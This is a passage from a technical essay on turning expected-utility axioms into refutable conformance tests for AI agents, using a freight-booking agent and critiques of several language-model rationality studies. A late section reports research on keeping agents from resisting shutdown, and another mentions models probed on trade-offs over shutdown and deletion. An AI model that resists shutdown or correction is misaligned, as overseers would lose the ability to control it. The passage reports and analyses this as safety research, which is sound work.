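In a standard, an outcome list can serve the same purpose as those shared features. It states what the agent chooses between and which differences count. The standard's writers publish it before any test, so that a company cannot later explain away a cycle in the agent's preferences by citing a difference that is not on the list.

We can calculate how much this restricts the freight agent using the same 66 lotteries over on time, late and lost, whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. An agent that picks one lottery from each of their 2,145 pairs can answer in 2^2145 different ways, a number with 646 digits.

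If the agent maximizes expected utility with u(on time) = 1, u(lost) = 0 and u(late) in between, the order of two lotteries changes only when u(late) passes a fraction with a denominator of 10 or less, such as 1/2 or 7/10. The 31 such fractions between 0 and 1 divide the range into 32 intervals, and within each interval the ranking of all 66 lotteries stays the same. Leaving aside agents that are exactly indifferent between some of the lotteries, only 32 of the 2^2145 sets of answers fit such an agent. Allowing any order of the three outcomes raises the number to 192, so the axioms are far from trivial when the list of lotteries is fixed.

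A fixed list also lets a tester predict new choices. Once the tester has used the pair "late for sure" and "a 70% chance of on time" to find that u(late) = 0.7, the utility function predicts the agent's choice from every other pair. The custom-built function can't predict new choices, because the tester must already know what the agent will do to know which answer has utility 1. Brown and colleagues give a similar reason for assuming rationality: it lets a tester extrapolate a robot's behaviour to new situations.

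Successfully predicting an agent's choices would still not reveal what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour can come from an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward or from one that perfectly minimizes the negative of that reward, and that favouring the simpler explanation does not settle which is correct. This is a serious problem for inferring an agent's values, but it matters less for testing conformance, because both explanations predict the same choices and the axioms require only that some utility function fit them.

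With a fixed list, an agent can fail because its choices depend on a reasonable difference that the list's writers left out. The shopper would fail under a list that mentioned only oranges and grapes. A company should therefore be able to ask for additions before the test, but each addition makes violations harder to find. If the list distinguishes every booking by the offer turned down for it, three questions about air, rail and sea involve six outcomes instead of three. Each outcome appears in only one question, so the answers cannot form a cycle. Completeness would also require the agent to rank "air, having turned down rail" against "air, having turned down sea", but no offer can present that choice, because taking either option would mean turning down something other than rail or sea.

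The philosopher John Broome proposed allowing an addition only when it matters to rational preference, so that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes an exercise from Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods* about a man named Maurice. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. If cowardice is a difference of the kind Broome allows, then staying home after refusing the mountains is not the same outcome as staying home after refusing Rome, and Maurice's preferences contain no cycle. In the freight case, it is hard to think of a reason to value a sea booking differently because the rejected offer was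 air and not rail, so the company could not use that difference to excuse its agent.

Broome's rule depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, and the axioms were appealing partly because they avoid such judgements. An agent with unusual aims could fail because the writers did not recognize those aims. This is tolerable in a commercial standard, since a buyer of freight services knows which differences matter to its business. But a fail then means that the agent's choices are inconsistent given that list of differences, which is a weaker claim than that the agent is irrational.

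### Starting from the choices instead

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, try to do without an outcome list. They object that experiments on expected utility test both the theory and the experimenter's reading of the problem, and they do not want rationality to mean agreement with the experimenter. They cite Grabiszewski (2016), who showed that if an agent's preferences in a finite problem are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, the states and outcomes can always be redescribed so that the agent maximizes expected utility. Redescription can therefore excuse a violation of independence but not a cycle, provided the options themselves stay the same.

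In Blume and colleagues' theory, the agent chooses between short programs, and the tester assumes nothing about what the programs lead to. Take four programs for booking freight:

- P1: book rail.
- P2: if there is a port strike, book rail; otherwise book sea.
- P3: if there is a port strike, book sea; otherwise book rail.
- P4: book sea.

P1 and P2 differ only when there is no strike, in which case P1 books rail and P2 books sea. P3 and P4 differ in the same way. Therefore, under the theory's main axiom, cancellation, an agent that ranks P1 at least as high as P2 must also rank P3 at least as high as P4. An agent that strictly prefers P1 to P2 and P4 to P3 violates the axiom. The tester can show this without mentioning lateness or loss.

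They prove that preferences between programs satisfy an extended form of cancellation if and only if some expected-utility description fits them. The description consists of states, outcomes and a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent ranks one program at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. If the preferences are also complete, a single pair is enough. The states and outcomes are derived from the preferences rather than specified in advance.

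This partly answers the triviality objection, since it shows that choices can refute a theory of rational preference without an outcome list. But the tester still has to decide which programs to offer and when two texts describe the same program. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when told how many patients survived, and 44% did when equivalent figures gave the number who died. Their theory allows one person to choose both ways, as long as she does not recognize that the figures are equivalent. A freight agent that treated "2% lost" and "98% not lost" differently could pass for the same reason, though most buyers would not want it to.

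They also give a version of the theorem with outcomes fixed beforehand, as with insurance payouts. It needs more axioms, one of which says that the ranking of outcomes must not depend on which conditions hold. An agent would violate that axiom if it ranked "late" above "lost" in most weeks but reversed them during a strike. In the version without fixed outcomes, "late in a strike" could count as a different outcome. A published list therefore seems the better choice for a commercial test. Questions like the one about P1 to P4 would be a useful supplement when a company disputes the list.

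### Options that extend over time

So far each booking has been a separate choice. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, usually over a long series of actions that affect what it encounters later. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what the axioms apply to in this setting. It defines a history, or trajectory, as an alternating sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on). A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each history of a given length, so an option is a lottery whose outcomes are histories. If preferences between such lotteries satisfy the four vNM axioms, they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on histories.

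That function may depend on anything in a history, so the custom-built one is allowed. Bowling and colleagues narrow the choice with a fifth axiom. They state it as an indifference between lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utility. For each step t, meaning one observation and the action that follows, there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

> u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

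If this axiom holds and the empty history has utility 0, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. The reward is then "Markov", meaning it depends only on the current step.

This axiom excludes some sensible aims. Suppose a company wants to alternate its loads between carriers X and Y to avoid depending on either. It ranks the two-booking histories XY and YX above XX and YY, and its preferences between lotteries over these histories satisfy all four vNM axioms. But the company prefers Y after X and X after Y. Because γ(t) is never negative, the first booking cannot reverse the ranking of what follows, so no reward for single bookings expresses the company's aim. David Abel and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no such reward, and Bowling and colleagues analyse an example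 from that paper with this alternating pattern.

A tester who listed single bookings as the outcomes would record an inconsistency when the agent chose X over Y one week and Y over X the next. The tester should instead list pairs of bookings, or treat "X, after a load with Y" as a separate outcome. Broome's rule would allow this addition, since the company has a reason to care about the difference.

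Another approach would be to describe each history only by the stream of rewards it earned under the training reward. This would make a shorter list, but it assumes that the trained agent's preferences depend on nothing else, and a buyer may well want to test that assumption.

Bowling and colleagues also distinguish goals based on the agent's observations from goals based on its designer's observations, which may include more. The freight agent might never learn whether a shipment arrived, but the outcome list can still include late arrival if the offers state its probability. The list should not include the crew's working conditions if no offer mentions them, because the agent's choices could be consistent on them only by luck.

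Some training objectives conflict with the axioms. Designers often want an agent to maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit, and Bowling and colleagues show that this aim can violate both independence and continuity. For example, suppose the freight agent saves as much money as it can while keeping the chance of late delivery at or below 10%. It rejects a carrier that saves $100 but has a 16% chance of being late in favor of one that saves nothing but is always on time. Now suppose that, after the agent chooses, a coin toss decides whether the chosen carrier or the company's own truck takes the load, and the truck is always on time but saves nothing. Choosing the cheaper carrier now gives only an 8% chance of lateness and an average saving of $50, so the agent chooses it. Independence requires the same choice with and without the coin toss. A company that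 sets such an objective should expect its agent to fail a standard that includes independence, however well the training worked.

### Which agent is under test

Changing the agent between questions can also produce apparent violations. The agent under test is therefore one exact configuration of model version, instructions, memory, tools and sampling settings. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note that economic experiments on language models lack established guidelines, and propose eight tactics.

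The version matters because models differ in which tasks they handle rationally. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. People often violate the axioms, so a new version of a model may conform to them less than the old one. If a supplier updates the model, the earlier test result no longer applies to the product.

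If the agent keeps a log, its earlier answers can influence later ones, and it might stay consistent just by copying them. If it starts each question afresh, it cannot follow Thornley's policy for avoiding losses. Session length also matters. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that language models become less faithful to an assigned persona in extended interactions, so an agent may behave differently by its five-hundredth shipment than it did over ten test questions. A tester should therefore use the memory settings and session lengths that the company will use.

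Tools can change the options. An agent that looks up a carrier's record online may choose using different probabilities from those in the offer. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is, affects how often the agent gives the same answer twice. The tester should set it to the value the company will use, even if another value would give more consistent answers.

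### Consistency within and across roles

Instructions often assign the agent a role, and some evidence suggests that this can make its choices less consistent. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, created a basic agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist by giving OpenAI's o1-mini model different system instructions. In each round, an agent divided 100 points between two products at given prices. Wen scored the choices with the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that a small allowance for error would remove every contradiction with utility maximization. The basic agent scored 0.916, the economist 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127.

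These are large differences, but the evidence is weak. Wen also counted violations of a consistency condition for such choices and found 99 for the basic agent, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so by that measure the expert did better than the basic agent. Wen describes the basic agent once as a version of o1-mini and once as a system that uses only simple rules. Wen's table also gives a score of 0.873 for GPT in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, whereas Andrews puts the average scores in that experiment above 0.997. VoxEU's *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2025), a column on similar budget decisions, reports that GPT's rationality scores were robust to demographics but sensitive to the context of the question. Wen's results are reason enough to fix the role during a test, but they do not establish that roles generally make agents less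 consistent.

Wen measured whether each agent was consistent with itself. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing only within that role, because it is not clear that an agent's answers in different roles should agree. Sometimes a role is meant to change the choices. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, test methods for making language models follow the risk preferences of particular personas. A model that did this well would choose differently as a cautious persona than as a bold one. A freight company might likewise want one role for medicines and another for gravel.

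But separate roles can still cost a company money if they handle the same bookings. Suppose the agent prefers rail to air in its day-shift role and air to rail in its night-shift role, and will pay $20 for a swap in either role. A broker can swap an air booking for rail during the day and swap it back at night. The company loses $40 and ends up with the booking it started with, even though the agent's preferences are consistent within each role.

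Unlimited roles would also bring back the triviality objection, because a company could declare a new role for every question and no two answers would have to agree. The writers should therefore require a company to list its roles before the test. The tester can then check each role separately, and require agreement only between roles that can trade the same bookings.

### A sample outcome list

The following list is an example for a freight agent with a single role. An outcome combines what happens to the shipment with the fee the company pays. "On time" means the shipment arrives by the promised hour, "late" means it arrives after that but within 14 days, and "lost" means it does not arrive within 14 days. An option is a lottery over these outcomes, and every offer states the probabilities.

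| Difference between two options | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of on time, late and lost | Yes | The company's customers care how a shipment ends |
| Fee | Yes | The company pays it, and a fee can separate preference from indifference |
| Carrier's name or mode of transport | No | The stated chances already reflect the carrier's record |
| Carrier of the previous load | No | This company has no wish to alternate; one that did would answer "yes" |
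| Offers that the agent turned down | No | They give no reason to value the booking differently |
| One carrier, or a broker who picks one by chance | No | The final chances are the same |
| Wording and order of the offers | No | They do not change the lottery |

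## Turning each axiom into a requirement that choices can refute

Once the options and the agent are fixed, the standard's writers can restate the axioms as numbered requirements that a record of choices can contradict. This is easier for some axioms than for others. Transitivity and independence are claims about all lotteries, so a single counterexample refutes either one. Continuity is partly a claim that certain probabilities exist, so a tester who fails to find them hasn't refuted it and may just not have looked far enough. Completeness fails when the agent has no ranking between two options, and no single choice can show that.

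The standard also needs a rule for inferring preferences from choices. The examples below assume that an agent ranks the option it picks at least as high as the other, and that its answers are stable. If the agent also prefers any booking without a fee to the same booking with one, then picking air with a $1 fee over rail means it strictly prefers air to rail, because it would rank air without the fee even higher.

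### Transitivity

Three answers are enough to refute transitivity:

- air over rail
- rail over sea
- sea with a $1 fee over air

By transitivity, an agent that gives the first two answers ranks air at least as high as sea, but the third answer shows that it strictly prefers sea. Only one of the three questions needs a fee, which rules out indifference among the carriers. A requirement might therefore read:

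> R1. If the agent picks p over q and q over r, it does not pay a fee to get r instead of p.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also treats transitivity as a finite requirement on a "closed triad", meaning three options with every pair compared.

R1 works only if the standard also requires completeness. An agent with preferential gaps among the three carriers must still pick one when asked, so its picks could form a cycle even though it prefers none of them to another. If the writers allow gaps, they need a stricter rule for reading choices, such as counting a preference only when the agent makes the same choice every time. They would need to repeat questions anyway, because a language model's answers can vary. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that noise around a single ranking does not explain all the inconsistencies.

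Psychologists have long run such tests on people. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied choice experiments designed for people to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. It used Bayesian model selection, which compares how well statistical models explain the data, to decide whether the answers violated transitivity.

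### Independence

For independence, the tester needs two related questions. The first is a choice between "late for certain" and a gamble with an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of lost. For the second, suppose there is a 75% chance that customs officers seize the load whatever the agent books. Each option is then a mixture of the original, at 25%, with "lost":

- late for certain becomes 25% late, 75% lost
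- the gamble becomes 20% on time, 80% lost

With u(on time) = 1 and u(lost) = 0, the agent should choose the certain delay in the first question if u(late) is greater than 0.8. In the second question, it should choose the 25% chance of late if 0.25 · u(late) is greater than 0.20, which is the same condition. Two of the four possible pairs of answers therefore conflict.

| First question | Second question | u(late) that fits |
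|---|---|---|
| Late for certain | 25% late | 0.8 or more |
| Gamble | 20% on time | 0.8 or less |
| Late for certain | 20% on time | None, except exactly 0.8 |
| Gamble | 25% late | None, except exactly 0.8 |

At exactly 0.8 the agent is indifferent both times and may answer in any way. A fee on the option it picks in the second question removes this excuse:

> R2. If the agent picks p over q, it does not pay a fee to get a mixture with q instead of the same mixture with p.

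The freight agent with u(late) = 0.7 passes because it takes the gamble in the first choice and the 20% chance of on-time delivery in the second. Many people would fail this test. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the same probabilities with sums of money in 1979, and most of their subjects took the certain prize in one question and the 20% gamble in the other.

If the tester words the second question as "a 25% chance of the offer above", the agent has to work out the final chances itself. A conflict between its answers might then come from a failure to reduce compound lotteries, so a tester who wants to test independence alone should state the final chances.

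### Continuity

An agent that will not accept any chance of loss to avoid a delay violates continuity. Suppose a tester offers it a choice between "late for certain" and gambles that arrive on time except for a 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 chance of loss. The agent takes the delay every time. But an agent that satisfies continuity would do the same if its utilities were 0 for loss, 1 for on time and 0.9999999 for late, since even the safest gamble would be worth only 0.999999 to it. The tester could try smaller risks, but any finite list of questions includes a smallest risk, and a value of u(late) close enough to 1 will explain all the refusals.

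Asking every question on a fixed list doesn't help. For example, there are 66 lotteries over on time, late and lost whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. An agent that always chooses the smaller chance of loss, and considers punctuality only to break ties, ranks them in the same order as an expected-utility maximizer with utilities of 1 for on time, 0.95 for late and 0 for lost. For the maximizer, a difference of 0.1 in the chance of loss is worth at least 0.095, while the largest possible difference in punctuality is worth only 0.05. The two agents therefore make the same choice in all 2,145 pairs.

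Testers who want to include continuity can instead use a single-switch test. They hold one option fixed, such as "late for certain", and offer it against gambles between on time and lost, raising the chance of on time from 0 to 100% in steps. The requirement is:

> R3. As the chance of the better outcome rises, the agent switches from the certain option to the gamble at most once.

This requirement is sensible, but an agent that breaks it violates at least one other axiom, transitivity or independence. Suppose the agent takes the gamble at a 40% chance of on time and the certain delay at 60%. By transitivity, it ranks the 40% gamble at least as high as the 60% gamble. But Li proves from independence, without using continuity, that an agent that prefers on time to lost must prefer the larger chance of on time. By contrast, the agent that refuses every risk takes the delay at every step below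 100% and the gamble at 100%. It switches only once, so it passes, even though continuity was supposed to exclude it.

An agent may also not switch within the range tested. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck gave eight language models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion and capability restrictions, among other things, and varied the intensity of each scenario. Only 15 of the 48 combinations of model and category had a switching point within the range, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A missing switch could mean that the model refuses to trade, that it would trade at a more extreme value, or that it is not responding to the scenario's intensity. None of these shows, without further evidence, that the model violates continuity.

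The writers could set a limit, such as requiring the agent to accept a one-in-a-million chance of loss to avoid a certain delay. One answer could refute that requirement, but the requirement would also fail the agent with u(late) = 0.9999999, which satisfies all four axioms. A company may want such a limit, but it should not call the limit continuity, because it concerns how much the agent should dislike losing a shipment.

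### Completeness and the sweetening test

An agent that must pick one of two options will do so whether or not it can rank them, so forced choices hide violations of completeness. The agent may pick different options when the question is repeated, but an indifferent agent could do that too.

A sweetening test, in which the tester slightly improves one option and asks again, can separate the two cases. If the agent is indifferent between the original air and rail offers, it must prefer the improved rail offer to air. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument.

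Suppose the tester raises rail's chance of being on time from 50% to 52% and lowers its chance of being late to 48%. An agent with u(late) = 0.8 values the original rail offer and air equally, at 0.9, and the better rail offer at 0.904, so it should now always pick rail. An agent whose utility functions include every u(late) between 0.6 and 0.9 values the better rail offer at anything from 0.808 to 0.952. Air is still worth 0.9 under all of these functions, so some rank rail higher and others rank air higher, and the agent may still pick either.

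> R4. If the agent picks p on some occasions and q on others, it always picks a slightly improved q over p.

Before using this requirement, the tester should check that the agent reliably picks the 52% rail offer over the 50% one. If it doesn't, it may not have noticed the improvement. The improvement should also be small. When rail has more than a 75% chance of being on time, it is better than air under every function in the agent's set, so a tester who went straight to 80% would miss the gap. Improving the offer in steps shows roughly how wide the gap is.

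The same record could come from an agent that ranks every pair of options but treats close ones as equal. It might treat air as equal to both the original rail offer and the better one, while preferring the better rail offer to the original. That agent violates transitivity rather than completeness, so a tie that survives sweetening shows only that the agent violates one axiom or the other. A standard that requires both axioms can still use R4, but one that allows incomplete preferences cannot.

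### Testing a language model on all four

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four axioms with multiple-choice questions. Its sample questions ask the model to answer only "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Sample question | How the answers count |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked twice with the order reversed | The model complies if it makes the same choice both times |
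| Transitivity | Every pair from three acts: a lie that saves a life, a silence that lets a person die, a truth that leads to a death | The model complies if its three answers are transitive |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | Extra switches lower the score |
| Independence | A 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise | The model complies if the shared chance of $10 leaves its original preference unchanged |

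They compared several families of models with and without "thinking", the text that some models generate before a final answer. Models with thinking complied with the axioms more often, across families and sizes. The team concluded that using models without thinking in economic or game-theoretic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", and later analyzed the preferences of only the models with thinking.

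The improvement may well be real, but the questions are not good enough to show how far these models satisfy the axioms.

Tak and colleagues' completeness score reasonably counts an answer such as "incomparable" as a violation, but it also counts a choice that changes with the order of the options. An agent that is indifferent and takes whichever option comes first still has complete preferences. A standard should therefore make consistency across orderings a separate requirement. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists commutativity, which means that swapping the options does not change the judgement, separately from transitivity and negation invariance.

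The score can also miss gaps. In one published example, Qwen3-8B is asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In its thinking text, it goes back and forth over the unknown interest rate, writes both "I'm not sure" and "I'm not certain", and finally answers "Indifferent". If it gave that answer with the options in either order, its preference would presumably count as complete, even though the text looks more like an inability to decide. A sweetening test could check this by offering $101 today against $105 tomorrow. The thinking text can't settle it, because it doesn't always match the answer. When choosing between $20 and $30, the same model concluded in its thinking text that it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not really receive money, but then answered that it preferred $30.

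The transitivity questions come closest to testing the right thing, but a model that ignored the options and always answered "A" would pass the sample triple. Option A is the lie against the truth, silence against the truth, and the lie against silence, so the model would rank the lie above silence and silence above the truth. If option A in the third question were silence instead, the model would still pass, with silence ranked first. It would fail only if each of the three acts were option A once. Asking every pair in both orders would expose such a model in all these cases.

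The sample questions for continuity and independence include an instruction to maximize monetary gain. In the continuity question, the gamble has an expected value of 10 + 20p dollars, with p as a fraction, so a model that follows the instruction should switch at 50%. A model that calculates the expected value correctly will pass even if it has no preferences of its own about risk, and one that makes arithmetic mistakes may fail.

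The sample independence question is too easy even without the instruction. Anyone who likes money would prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, because the remaining 33% is the same in both. Most people who make the Allais choices would answer it correctly. A question can reveal the Allais pattern only if neither option is better in every respect, as in the freight pair.

Tak and colleagues say they gave the instruction because they needed to know how the model ranks the basic options before mixing them. But they could have asked the model for its ranking first and built the mixtures from its answers. They also found that thinking models tended to maximize expected money in later tasks without being told to, so the instruction may have made little difference to those models. The instruction is still a poor choice for a standard, because a buyer wants to know what the agent prefers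 under the instructions it will actually have.

The team also tried to change the models' emotions, either by prompting them to act afraid, angry, sad or joyful, or by adding vectors to their internal activations. Both methods lowered the consistency scores only modestly. But prompts that induced fear greatly changed the choices themselves, and Qwen3 almost stopped gambling even when the gamble had a higher expected value. An agent's preferences can therefore change a lot while its consistency score stays nearly the same.

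### Choices from longer menus

The vNM axioms cover comparisons between two lotteries at a time, but a freight agent usually has more than two offers. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, presented at ICLR 2026) tests whether language models choose consistently when the menu changes. Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters recommended films in scenarios built from MovieLens-100K, a collection of film ratings.

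The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases. Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that includes it. The models violated this in 37–65% of cases, and they violated a closely related condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, in 30–59%. Under expansion consistency, if two options are both among the best on a menu, adding more options cannot leave only one of them among the best. The models violated this in only 4–6% of cases.

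These rates are not directly comparable, because random choice violates some conditions more often than others. An agent that chose at random between each pair of three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. If it chose at random from a menu of three, and again after one of the rejected options was removed, it would change its choice half the time. Upadhyay's models violated transitivity far less often than random choice would, but their contraction results are close to what random choice from short menus would give.

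Suppose the freight agent picks air from a menu of air, rail and sea, but pays a fee to have rail instead of air when sea is unavailable. Air would have to rank both above and below rail, which contradicts the assumption that one ranking determines the agent's choices from every menu. The pattern doesn't violate any particular vNM axiom, so a standard for an agent that chooses from long menus needs a separate requirement to cover it. Passing a test on pairs is weak evidence that the agent would meet this requirement.

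### An agent that ought to fail

Sometimes a developer wants an agent to violate completeness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which discusses how to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown, reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on proposals by Thornley, trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The idea is that an agent with no preference for a longer history has no reason to prevent its own shutdown.

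Such an agent cannot have complete and transitive preferences unless it is indifferent among everything. Suppose the agent prefers a short history a to another short history b, and c is a longer history. The specification forbids a preference between c and either of the others. If its preferences were complete, the agent would have to be indifferent between c and a, and between c and b. Transitivity would then make it indifferent between a and b, contradicting its preference for a. The agent must therefore have gaps in its preferences, and it should fail R4, because replacing b with the better history a must not break the tie with c.

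Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In these gridworlds, agents could press a button to extend the game, and the training reward encouraged them to choose randomly among the available lengths. The evaluation scored each agent on Neutrality, which measures whether it avoids favouring any length, and Usefulness, which measures how well it pursues its goal within each length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both. Small gridworlds are much simpler than a freight business, and random choice is evidence of a missing preference only if we adopt a rule that interprets it that way. But the project shows that developers can write and test a specification that deliberately omits completeness, and a standard that required completeness would reject the resulting agents.

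### Machine-readable axioms

A wording error in an axiom can change which agents pass, as the one-way version of independence does. One precaution is to write the definitions in a language that a computer can check. Li does this in Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Li defines lotteries, states the axioms and proves that preferences satisfying them have an expected-utility representation.

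A proof assistant can verify that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are the ones the author intended. Li's continuity axiom, as printed, is too strong. The usual version applies when p ≻ q and q ≻ r, while Li's applies when p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, which allows p and q to be the same lottery.

Let p and q both be "on time for sure" and r be "lost for sure". Li's axiom then requires a weight α below 1 such that

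> mix(on time, lost, α) ≻ on time.

The agent would have to prefer some risk of loss to guaranteed punctuality, which independence forbids if it prefers on time to lost. The same argument applies to any strict preference, so only an agent that is indifferent among all lotteries satisfies Li's printed axioms. The theorem is true for that agent, since a utility of 0 for every outcome represents its preferences, but an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would fail a standard that copied the text. Making both comparisons in the continuity condition strict fixes the error. Li writes that preferences based on a utility function were checked against all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence, and checking continuity would have exposed the error.

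Li also applies the formalization to reward models, which learn to score outcomes from people's comparisons. The paper describes a proof that such models satisfy completeness and transitivity under certain conditions. In the code, however, this claim is an axiom, something Lean accepts without proof, and the appendix acknowledges as much. The conditions are weak:

- The data must contain at least one comparison.
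- No comparison may appear in both directions.
- The model must rank the first option in each comparison at least as high as the second.

Data in which air beats rail, rail beats sea and sea beats air would pass, because the code checks only for direct contradictions. A model that gives every outcome the same score would fit these and any other data, since "at least as high" includes ties.

The definitions also allow a counterexample to the axiom itself. A reward model in Li's code has a utility function and a preference relation. The relation follows expected utility by default, but Lean lets users replace that default when they construct a model. Suppose the data contain one comparison, air over rail, and the model's relation holds only for that pair. The data are nonempty and consistent, and the model fits them. Yet the model does not rank sea against rail, or even sea against itself,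 so its preferences are incomplete, while the axiom implies that they are complete. Lean could derive a contradiction from this and then prove any statement.

If nobody replaces the default, the axiom is unnecessary, because ranking by expected utility is complete and transitive whatever the data. The code then doesn't test whether a trained system's choices follow its learned scores, which a conformance test must do. Li's code for extracting a utility function from preferences is also a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, and the sample results, such as 0.85 for Apple shares, appear only in comments.

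An older formalization, Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), looks like a better starting point. It uses Isabelle, another proof assistant. In *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Parsert writes independence in the two-way form, for every weight above 0 and up to 1. Parsert and Kaliszyk also describe the axioms as necessary and sufficient for an expected-utility function. Proving necessity means proving that every expected-utility maximizer satisfies the axioms, and that proof would be impossible with Li's version of continuity.

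## Testing all the axioms together on a finite record of choices

Suppose the freight agent gives these three answers:

- rail over air
- a gamble with a 75% chance of on time and a 25% chance of lost, over "late for certain"
- "on time for certain" with a $1 fee, over "lost for certain"

The record passes R1 because no lottery appears in two questions, so the answers can't form a chain. It also passes R2, because no question is a mixture of another. R3 and R4 need series of related questions, so they don't apply. Yet no utility function fits the record. The third answer lets us set u(on time) = 1 and u(lost) = 0. The first answer then requires u(late) to be at least 0.8, and the second requires it to be at most 0.75.

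The axioms rule out this record, but showing this requires a lottery that the tester never offered. Mixing each option in the second question half and half with "on time for certain" turns the gamble into an 87.5% chance of on time and turns "late for certain" into the rail offer. By independence, the agent ranks the 87.5% gamble at least as high as rail. It ranks rail at least as high as air, which has a 90% chance of on time. By transitivity, it ranks an 87.5% chance of on time at least as high as a 90% chance, with loss as the alternative in both cases, even though it prefers on time to lost.

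A tester could add the missing question to the list, but in other records, the choices would conflict through other lotteries missing from the list. Testing the whole record at once is safer.

### Whether any utility numbers fit

A record is rationalizable if some utility function would produce it. To find out, the tester subtracts the rejected lottery from the chosen one for each choice. Take the two conflicting answers about customs from the independence test. The agent picked "late for certain" over an 80% chance of on time, and then paid a fee to get a 20% chance of on time instead of a 25% chance of late. With the outcomes in the order (on time, late, lost), the differences are:

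- first choice: (0, 1, 0) − (0.8, 0, 0.2) = (−0.8, 1, −0.2)
- second choice: (0.2, 0, 0.8) − (0, 0.25, 0.75) = (0.2, −0.25, 0.05)

Multiplying each entry of a difference d by the utility of its outcome and adding the results gives u · d, the amount by which the chosen lottery's expected utility exceeds the other's. The tester needs utilities for which

> u · d ≥ 0 for every choice, and u · d ≥ 1 for every choice that the agent paid a fee to make.

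A paid choice requires only that u · d be greater than 0. But the scale of utility is arbitrary, so if any utilities fit, the tester can multiply them all by a number large enough to make u · d at least 1 for every paid choice. Requiring at least 1 also excludes an agent that is indifferent to everything, since its utilities would make u · d equal to 0. Finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities like these is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for long lists.

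No utilities fit the customs answers. Adding the first difference to four times the second gives (0, 0, 0), so u · d for the first choice plus four times u · d for the second must equal 0. But under the requirements, this total must be at least 4.

The weights 1 and 4 are a certificate of failure. A certificate gives every choice a weight of 0 or more, with at least one paid choice above 0, so that the weighted differences add up to zero. By a standard result in linear algebra, either some utilities fit the choices or a certificate exists, but never both. A company that disputes a fail can therefore check the certificate by hand instead of trusting the tester's software. For the three answers at the start of this section, the weights are 2, 1 and 0.05.

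The certificate also shows how the agent can lose money. Suppose a broker asks the first customs question with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5. If the agent answers as before, its overall chances are 16% on time, 20% late and 64% lost. If it gave the opposite answers, these chances would be the same and it would never pay the fee.

If some utilities fit the record, they rank every lottery, including those the tester never offered, and that full ranking satisfies all four axioms. A record therefore passes if and only if an agent that satisfies the axioms could have produced it. The tester doesn't need to test continuity separately, because no finite record can refute it.

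Andrews argues that theorems with this "if and only if" form suit the evaluation of AI systems. Most tests of language models examine selected axioms, so a model that passes them might still fail a different test of the same answers. If the answers pass an exact test, no further analysis of them can show a violation of the chosen standard. The tester also needs no answer key, because the test compares a model's responses only with each other. Checking many combinations of choices is impractical with human subjects, but a tester can cheaply generate thousands of questions for a language model. The guarantee covers only the recorded answers, however, and adding the agent's next choice could make the record fail the test.

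The same program handles longer menus by counting a pick from five offers as four choices, one against each rejected offer. If the agent picks air from a menu of air, rail and sea, and later pays to have rail instead of air, the two utility differences cancel and the record fails. Aumann's representation still uses a single utility function, so the program also works for a standard that does not require completeness, as long as the tester enters only the choices that the standard counts as preferences.

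### Dividing a budget

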